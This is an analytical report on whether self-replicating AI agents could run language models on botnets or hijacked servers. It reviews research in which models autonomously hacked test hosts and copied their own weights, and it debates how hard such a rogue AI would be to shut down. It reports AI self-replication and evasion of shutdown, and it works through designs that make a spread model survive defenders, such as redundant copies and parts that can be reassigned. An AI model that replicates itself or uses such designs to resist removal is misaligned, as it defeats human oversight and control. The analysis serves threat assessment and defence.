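The team tested installing the model separately, on the five designated hosts with real cards attached and full access already granted. The worm set up a working local model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying only the agent program worked in 30 of the 32. Most of the difference came from having to install and configure the extra software that a model needs.

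### Why nobody split the model

Guan and colleagues chose a model that fits on one card because the most capable models need too much hardware for a worm to carry them with it. Splitting a model that small across several machines would have brought only disadvantages. If a target takes 300 queries and each answer is 500 tokens long, the model has to generate 150,000 tokens. At the 0.83 tokens per second that Petals reached across two continents, generating them one after another would take 50 hours.

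Sending queries to a complete model uses very little bandwidth, because only text is sent. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kB of text, which takes 0.04 seconds to send at 8 megabits per second, the low end of the estimate for infected devices. In a split model as wide as Kimi K3, the same prompt produces 143 MB of activations to send at every boundary between nodes.

Delay also matters less, because a weak machine waits for the network once per answer, while a split model waits at every link for every token. If a query passes through seven other machines with 40 milliseconds of delay per link, the round trip adds 0.56 seconds to the whole answer. In the earlier example of a 20-node chain, link delay would add 400 seconds to a 500-token answer.

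The strong machines still have to do all the model's computing. According to Guan and colleagues, a card with 96 GB could handle about six queries at once, and one with 80 GB about three. If those loads filled both cards, each query needed about 5 GB for its cache, and the weights and other fixed data took up about 64 GB, twice the memory of the largest gaming card.

The pool had two cards per run, so by the end each card served about ten infected machines. At the same ratio, a botnet of a million television boxes would need 100,000 cards of this size if all the boxes were active. A network with fewer cards could still work, but its machines would wait longer for answers.

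It is also unclear how weak a machine can be and still run the agent program. The test network included simulated cameras and sensors, but these were virtual machines running ordinary versions of Linux. A real camera with tens of megabytes of memory might not have room for the program.

### Whole models copied between servers

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether a model could copy its own weights to another machine and start them there. Air, Volkov and colleagues published the results in May 2026 as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered queries. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

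| Model | Graphics cards | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 7% for the largest model and 27% for Qwen3.6-27B. The smallest model did best, though with so few attempts its lead over the largest could partly be chance. The smallest model uses all its parameters for each token, while the 122-billion-parameter model uses only 10 billion.

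These percentages come from runs on pairs of software containers (isolated environments that act like separate computers) on the same server. The weights therefore crossed the internet only when a model downloaded them from a public site, which happened in a minority of successful runs.

The copy worked in all nine runs in which the largest model's weights reached the target, so graphics memory did not limit the success rates. When copying failed, according to Air and colleagues, it was typically because the transfer timed out or the model ran out of room for its working text. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026, could not copy itself because it had no access to its own weights. It installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead and succeeded in 81% of its attempts.

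### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

For a test over the internet, Air and colleagues rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three had an A100 GPU and the other had an H100, each with 80 GB of memory. The researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model copied itself to the second machine, the new copy copied itself to the third, and the copy there copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, or about 54 minutes per copy.

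This shows the process can work over long distances, but the researchers don't give a success rate. If each step succeeded independently a third of the time, as in the container tests, a chain of three would work about once in 27 tries. With the larger Qwen model in containers, the success rate per step fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%, though each step had a different target.

The chain probably also depended on fast connections. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB. Sending that much in 54 minutes requires an average of 133 megabits per second, even if the model does nothing else in that time. At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each transfer would take two hours. The 122-billion-parameter model's files are about 119 GB and would take almost four and a half hours at that speed. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter would cut the smaller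 model's transfer to about half an hour, but the copy might be less capable.

Distance did no lasting harm because the internet carried the weights only once per copy. After that, each machine ran its model alone.

### What the laboratories provided

Neither study required a model to find suitable machines in the real world. Every host in the Toronto network was deliberately vulnerable, nobody defended the network, and all the machines could reach each other. The Palisade targets were easy and had no defences, and each had a powerful enough graphics card and enough disk space for the weights. The prompt gave the model their locations.

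In the Toronto network, five of 33 hosts (15%) were supposed to have a large data-centre or workstation card. That share is far higher than in any known botnet, because most botnets consist of cameras, routers and television boxes.

The two teams describe the supply of such cards differently. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre cards in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB. They base this mainly on $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per card. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million cards, but some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the true number may be lower. Air and colleagues stress that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable cards. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that have such cards and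 are also vulnerable.

Both can be right, because millions of cards would be plenty for a worm, but most belong to companies that have a strong reason to notice when somebody else uses them. Renting is easier. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s, though the provider can switch off a rented machine.

### One small model per machine instead of one large model

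The studies suggest a design that avoids most of the problems of Petals and similar systems. Each strong machine holds a complete, smaller model, and weaker machines can send it queries. No activations cross the internet, so the model generates text as fast as it would on any single machine with the same card.

This design is also much less vulnerable to churn. Eight 80 GB cards could hold eight copies of the Toronto worm's model, or just fit one copy of the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, at about 630 GB, divided among them. Suppose each card is in a separate machine, and each machine independently has a 99% chance of staying for the next hour. The divided model then has a 15% chance of running for a full day without losing a part. The chance that all eight complete copies of the worm's model disappear within the day is less than 1 in 200,000, even if none are replaced.

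The copies don't need each other, so somebody trying to remove the system would have to find every copy. Weak machines are less independent, because they are useless to the system once they can't reach a model.

The design sacrifices ability. Fewer than half of the Toronto worm's attempts on a target succeeded. Guan and colleagues attribute most failures to the limited skill of their small model and expect better models to make fewer mistakes. The worm still spread because other copies tried again. Repeated attempts help when a task has to succeed only once, but they can't replace a more capable model on every task.

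### How far single-card models trail the best

Epoch AI has estimated that the abilities of the best models take 6 to 12 months to become available on a single top gaming graphics card, such as the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500. The estimate uses data up to August 2025, and Epoch AI does not appear to have updated it since.

The researchers first worked out the largest model that fits on the card:

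graphics memory = weights + key-value cache + working space

They assumed 4-bit weights, which average 0.54 bytes per parameter including the scaling factors. They also allowed about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for working space. This gives a limit of about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, they used 28 billion.

They then collected test scores for the best open models under the limit and for the best models of any kind. For each group they fitted a straight line of score against release date, then measured the average gap in months between the two lines. If the small models' line reaches a score in August that the leaders' line reached in January, the lag at that point is seven months.

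| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |

The four results are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on users' preferences. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

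Newer figures cover open models of every size, including those far too large for one card. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. Single-card models can't be ahead of the best open models, so their lag is presumably at least as long. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The single-card estimate relies heavily on public tests, so it probably understates the lag.

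Long tasks also reduce the size of the model a card can run. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 16 GB and leave room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer model designs with smaller caches would leave room for more.

The estimate is of little use for judging ordinary home computers. With the same allowances for cache and working space, a common 8 GB gaming card would have no room for weights. Such a card can still run a smaller model, which needs less cache, but that model would trail the best ones by more than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for models that run on a card with four times the memory.

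## Whether a botnet could hold a large model: the cases compared

Models that fit on one graphics card are less capable than the best ones, so there would still be a reason to split a large model across many machines. The table compares the main attempts to run or train models outside a single data centre. It also includes two pools of ordinary computers that never ran a model. Training speeds are averages over the whole run.

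| Case | Task and parameters | Memory per node | Link | Nodes at once | Speed | Central components | Owners' consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding@home | Protein simulation | Home PC | Household internet | about 1 million | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Project's servers | Yes |
| Sality | Botnet of PCs, no model | Ordinary PC | Internet | up to 1 million | – | None | No |
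| Petals, widest test | Running, 176 billion | 17 GB on average | Internet, two continents | 14 | 0.83 tokens per second | None for finding servers | Yes |
| Parallax | Running, 32 billion | 24–32 GB | 10 ms between data centres | 7 | up to 0.40 requests per second | Scheduler | Yes |
| exo on Macs | Running, 1 trillion | 256–512 GB | Cables in one room | 4 | 28 tokens per second | None | Yes |
| INTELLECT-1 | Training, 10 billion | 640 GB | Internet, three continents | up to 14 | 280,000 tokens per second | Organisers' approval | Yes |
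| INTELLECT-2 | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 96 GB in one sufficient machine | Internet | over 800 in total | one round of answers in 29 minutes | Training cluster, relays, validators | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | Training, 72.7 billion | 1.4 TB | Internet | about 17 | 140,000 tokens per second | Validator, cloud storage | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B | Training, 8.6 billion | at least 24 GB | Internet | about 100 | 170,000 tokens per second | Admission, first and last stages, averaging | Yes |
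| Toronto worm | Running whole copies of a small model | 80 GB for each copy | Isolated test network | 20 of 33 hosts | half the hosts in five days | Shared pool of graphics cards | Researchers' own test machines |
| Palisade's chain | Copying a whole model, 27 billion | 80 GB | Internet, three continents | 4 | 54 minutes per copy | None after the start | Machines rented by the researchers |

No case combines a large model, weak machines and unwilling owners. In every case where people split one model across several machines, the owners had agreed to take part. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues and Air and colleagues, AI systems took over computers without human help, but each model ran whole on powerful hardware, and the researchers had supplied every target. Botnets have far more machines than any of these projects, but their known uses need little coordination between machines.

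The projects that split a model used few nodes, most with a lot of memory. Petals ran a split model over the real internet on 14 servers, the most in any of these tests. Pluralis-8B had about 100 machines, 44 of which belonged to the organiser. Smaller models did better on the same software because they needed fewer servers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) cites a speed of up to six tokens per second for Petals with a 70-billion-parameter model.

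Most of the cases also had a central part that somebody could have switched off. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation: a single server that combines the results of training, and an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. They wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had yet removed both, nor did the later runs in the table. Running a finished model is easier to decentralise than training one, as Petals showed. Its public network seems to have faded without anybody shutting it down.

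### A trillion parameters on 84 home computers

Nobody has published a test of a trillion-parameter model on a large pool of home computers, so the figures below were calculated for this comparison, not measured.

At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. If a common gaming PC has 6 GB of its 8 GB of graphics memory free for weights, the model needs

500 GB ÷ 6 GB = 83.3, or 84 machines

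This assumes the software can cut the model into pieces of exactly the right size. If the model had 93 layers, like Kimi K3, each layer would take up about 5.4 GB, and keeping the layers whole would require 93 machines.

With a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, a token takes 4.2 seconds to get through the chain, not counting computing time. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens one after another would wait 4.9 days for the network alone. At 50 tokens per second, the same text would take 33 minutes.

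Computing would add little time. A model like Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters per token, has to read about 26 GB of weights for each one. Gaming cards with a modest memory bandwidth of 250 GB per second can do this in about a tenth of a second in total across the chain.

Upload speed matters mainly for prompts. At 20 megabits per second, the 14 kB of activations for one token take 6 milliseconds to send, which adds half a second over the chain. A 10,000-token prompt takes 57 seconds per hop. If every machine waited for the whole prompt before passing it on, the prompt would need 80 minutes to reach the end. Sending the prompt in pieces, like the micro-batches described earlier, shortens this. With n machines, k pieces and a transfer time t for the whole prompt, the total is

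(n + k − 1) · t / k

With 20 pieces, this takes 103 × 2.9 seconds, or about five minutes. That is slow but tolerable for an agent that will spend days on its answer.

Departures are a worse problem. If each machine stays for 10 hours on average, one of the 84 leaves about every 7 minutes, which adds up to nearly 1,000 departures in 4.9 days. With Petals' repair method, the client has to resend 14 kB for every token so far after each departure. Once the text reaches 75,000 tokens, resending takes about 7 minutes at 20 megabits per second, the same as the average time between departures. Generation would then nearly stall, and the agent might never reach 100,000 tokens.

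A second machine could hold the same layers, receive the same activations and take over at once if the first failed, but doing this for every part would double the number of machines. For models with very small caches, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, regularly copying the cache elsewhere might require sending much less data than rebuilding it from the inputs after a failure.

### More memory, shorter delays and guessing ahead

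The next table shows how network time per token changes with the free memory per machine and the delay. The times include sending data at 20 megabits per second but exclude computing. The last column assumes speculative decoding with seven drafted tokens, which yields 3.9 tokens per pass at the acceptance rate of 0.78 used earlier.

| Free memory per machine | Machines | 20 ms per hop | 50 ms per hop | 100 ms per hop | 50 ms, seven drafted tokens |
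| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 GB (common gaming card) | 84 | 2.2 s | 4.7 s | 8.9 s | 2.1 s |
| 12 GB (16 GB card) | 42 | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 20 GB (24 GB card) | 25 | 0.64 s | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | 0.61 s |
| 64 GB (80 GB data-centre card) | 8 | 0.21 s | 0.45 s | 0.85 s | 0.20 s |
| 400 GB (Mac Studio with 512 GB) | 2 | 0.05 s | 0.11 s | 0.21 s | 0.05 s |

Guessing ahead only slightly more than doubles the speed here, because sending the activations for eight tokens takes 46 milliseconds at this upload speed, almost as long as the delay itself. On faster connections, the gain would approach a factor of 3.9.

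Memory makes the largest difference. With drafting, eight machines with 80 GB cards could generate 100,000 tokens in about five and a half hours, while the 84 gaming PCs would need 2.4 days.

The largest botnets are made up of much weaker devices, such as Android television boxes. If each box has 1 GB free, the model needs 500 of them, so each of its 93 layers would have to be spread over several boxes. Each token would have to go out to those boxes and back for every layer. At 50 milliseconds per hop, these hops alone would take 9.3 seconds per token. The boxes would also compute much more slowly than graphics cards. A botnet's device count is therefore a poor guide to whether it could run a large model at a useful speed.

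These times are for a single text. When the PCs process many texts at once, upload speed is the main limit on total output. At 20 megabits per second, each link can carry about 174 tokens per second, or 15 million a day. To reach that rate, the 84 PCs would need more than 800 texts in progress, each growing by one token every 4.7 seconds, and enough memory for all the texts' caches. They would also use all of their owners' upload bandwidth around the clock.

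Even for such parallel work, the same 84 PCs would produce 1,680 tokens per second if each ran its own small model at a modest 20 tokens per second, so splitting the large model across them makes sense only if the small one can't do the job.

### How many machines keep every part online

A split model works only while at least one machine with each part is online. If r machines hold each part and each is online with probability a, the chance that all of them are offline is (1 − a)ʳ. For a model in S parts, the chance that every part is available is

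(1 − (1 − a)ʳ)ˢ

If a model is split into 84 parts and each machine is online half the time, the model is available 92% of the time with ten holders per part but only 7% with five. Availability falls this sharply because the model is unavailable whenever any one of the 84 parts has no holder online. With five holders per part, a model in 25 parts would be available 45% of the time, and one in eight parts 78%, so machines with more memory also improve availability by allowing fewer, larger parts.

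| Each machine online | Holders per part for 99% availability | Machines in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours a day | 50 | 4,200 |
| 8 hours a day | 23 | 1,932 |
| 12 hours a day | 14 | 1,176 |
| 90% of the time | 4 | 336 |

The formula assumes that machines go offline independently. If they don't, the pool needs more holders than it predicts or a wider spread of locations, which lengthens the delays.

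A few thousand machines is a small number for a botnet. Even Sality's last 15,000 PCs, with half of them online and 6 GB of main memory free on each, would have had 45 TB, enough for 90 copies of the 500 GB model. Without graphics cards, they would have run it slowly, and their owners might have noticed the missing memory. Still, low speed and constant repairs are stronger objections to running a large model on a large botnet of PCs than total memory, which does not rule it out.

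### What reassigning parts costs

The availability formula also assumes that each machine always holds the same part, whereas Petals' servers can switch to whichever layers are most needed. With five holders per part there are 420 machines, of which about 210 are online at any time, and the model needs only 84. If any machine could instantly take over any part, availability would rise from 7% to nearly 100%.

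However, loading a new part takes time. A 6 GB part takes 40 minutes to download from one home computer that uploads at 20 megabits per second, or 8 minutes at 100 megabits per second. A machine that already had the part on its disk could load it in well under a minute, but storing many parts would use tens or hundreds of gigabytes of the owner's disk.

Suppose the network tries to keep two holders of every part online, and each of the 168 machines stays for 10 hours on average. About 17 machines then leave every hour. If a replacement takes 40 minutes to load, then about once an hour a part loses its remaining holder before the replacement is ready, which interrupts the model. If loading takes 8 minutes, this happens every four or five hours. With three holders of every part online and 8-minute loading, it would happen about once in nine days.

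Reassignment also makes such a network harder to disable. With fixed parts, 840 machines give 92% availability, but if defenders disabled a random half of them, availability would fall below 1%. If the machines could change parts freely, more than enough of the remaining 420 would still be online. Defenders would have to disable about 80% of the 840 before the average number online fell to 84, and they would have to do it faster than new machines joined.

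Dismantling the network would not delete the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the weights of the top open models take up only about 1 TB, and that nobody has found a way to prove that all copies of a model are gone. A surviving machine could download a missing part again from a public site or a private copy.

Long describes a design, Protocol Learning, in which this would not be possible. Paid participants train and run a model together, and nobody can ever extract the complete weights, a restriction meant to protect the participants' investment. If the protocol worked as intended, the model would be more fragile than an open one, because permanently losing every holder of one part would destroy that part.

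### The dispute over removing a rogue AI

People who disagree about whether a rogue AI could be shut down often have different hardware in mind. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. It saw no decisive barrier to such agents operating on a large scale.

The copying experiments of 2026 partly support METR's view. Models copied themselves to other powerful machines, and Air and colleagues write that once an agent spreads in this way, there is "no single off switch". They add that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware, though better small models could lower that barrier. The experiments measured only whether models could copy themselves, and Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no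 spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025. None of this depends on splitting a model across many computers, so METR's conclusion could be right even if nobody ever runs a large model on home computers.

*Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum post, notes that people have trained language models across the globe and predicts that "bot-net style distributed inference" will soon follow. It also predicts that a virus could run more than one 405-billion-parameter model across its network. At 4 bits per parameter, one model of that size would need 34 machines with 6 GB of free memory each. Network delay alone would be 1.7 seconds per token, so running it is conceivable.

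Distributed training runs are weaker evidence for distributed inference than they seem, because nodes in a training run can work alone for 20 or 40 minutes between exchanges, while a model split across computers needs the links between them for every token. Petals had shown that such inference was possible, but slow, before most of the large training runs took place. The post also calls it trivial to run a very large model on a household's phone, tablet and laptop, but together these rarely have anything like the 200 GB that the 405-billion-parameter model takes up at 4 bits. The one reply to the post objects to its proposal to disconnect infrastructure from the internet "regardless of the details" and suggests listening to the people responsible for power plants, but does not question the technical prediction.

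Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the claim more carefully in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They imagine a military AI that escapes its makers' control and spreads parts of its weights, with spare copies, over machines in many countries. If some hosts disappeared, the others would reroute the work and replace the missing parts. They concede that network delays, coordination and limited bandwidth would slow the system, but regard these as engineering hurdles. They expect its abilities to be a few years behind current ones.

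They are right about the rerouting, since Petals already does it. Their optimism about speed seems justified for bandwidth but less so for delay, which compression can't reduce. Using fewer hops would reduce delay, but it would require more memory in each machine or a smaller model, and either change would make the system less like a botnet of weak devices.

Dubber and Lazar also argue that defenders couldn't be sure they had finished until they had found every fragment. This overstates what one fragment can do. An eighty-fourth of a model can't produce text, and if the weights are public, an attacker could download the same data anyway. Defenders have much more reason to worry about a surviving complete copy, or a surviving program that can rebuild the network.

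They discuss the objection that the traffic from copying such large models would expose the machines. They answer that in several well-known data breaches, hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection. They also expect an attacker to put full copies only on machines with enough resources, such as idle GPU clusters. This is a fair answer for whole models on strong hosts, but it largely gives up the idea that any device could be used.

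### How much defenders could take away

Some sceptics accept that a rogue AI might be hard to eliminate, but expect defenders to limit it to a small share of the world's chips. It would have to keep evading or resisting people trying to shut it down. The more computing power it bought or stole, the more visible it would become. Meanwhile, AI companies with far more chips would keep improving their own models.

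The measured pools support this expectation. Even at its peak, Folding@home had less than a hundredth of the computing power of the largest data centres of 2025. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil calls training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, add that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power, so governments have few companies to watch. Since the article appeared, no public training run over the internet has come close to the size of the largest runs.

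The article makes a possible exception for reinforcement learning, which may be easier to spread across scattered computers. INTELLECT-2 later partly confirmed this, but it still needed a central cluster.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a small share of the chips may be enough, because a rogue AI doesn't have to train a leading model or control more chips than the AI companies to cause harm. People can buy gaming cards in shops and rent data-centre cards from many companies, some of which barely check who the customer is. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. He therefore considers restricting training much easier than restricting the use of a dangerous model after its release.

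The two sides are partly answering different questions. Limits on chips can keep a rogue AI from competing with the leading companies, and can make it hard to find somewhere to run a very large model quickly. They do much less to stop small models from running on single machines.

### Switching off data centres, home computers and the internet

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a rogue AI fairly simple to shut down if it runs only in data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, they think it is unclear whether shutdown is technically feasible. They suggest further research on shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyber weapons that reach a very large number of machines. They also suggest earlier steps, such as stricter identity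 checks by cloud providers.

Even in a data centre, shutting down a rogue model depends on somebody acting. The forum question *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks what would happen if someone told Amazon's cloud service that a rogue AI was running on its servers. Amazon's staff would have to believe the report and have the legal right to switch off a customer's machines. They would also have to act quickly. Air and colleagues put the time to make one copy at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. They suggest signs that defenders could look for, such as large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors, though both are common in ordinary AI work.

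The most drastic measures would affect split models and whole copies differently. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that explores electromagnetic pulses and shutting down global internet infrastructure, and warns that even these might fail, for example because some data centres have shielding. An internet outage would stop a split model at once, because it can't produce a token without the links between its machines. It could resume when the connections returned, if enough machines still had their parts. A whole copy on one server would keep running, but it couldn't spread or act online until the connection returned.

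Barnett also discusses limiting the memory of any computer cluster that regulators don't monitor, and asking internet providers to look for distributed training traffic. A memory limit could apply to the eight data-centre cards in the earlier table if they were in one place. It would not apply to 84 gaming PCs, each of which has less memory than any plausible limit. But those PCs would take over two days to generate the text that the eight cards could generate in an afternoon.

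A cluster of four desktop Macs costing about $40,000 can run a trillion-parameter model at a comfortable speed, at least for a single user. This weakens the argument by Kryś and colleagues that authorities can still control open models through the specialised hardware the models need. Kryś and colleagues also worry that a network of equals might leave authorities with nobody to approach. That remains plausible for inference, though Petals, the only comparable network over the internet, was slow.

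Long sees the participants' motives as the main obstacle to stopping the model. A valuable model would pay the people who host it, so they would be reluctant to disconnect, and a persuasive one could recruit more hosts. He writes that stopping it would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. By the availability formula, that condition is too strict, because the model stops when too few machines remain to hold every part, which can happen while many participants are still online.

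Long also suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could join a dangerous training run and ruin it with bad updates. This would work only if the network checked contributions poorly, and it would not affect a finished model that people were just running. But paid hosting would remove one of the main weaknesses of a botnet, because owners who earn money from a model have a reason to provide strong machines and keep them online. With machines that are online 90% of the time, the 84-part model needs 336 machines for 99% uptime, compared with 4,200 gaming PCs that are on for four hours a day.
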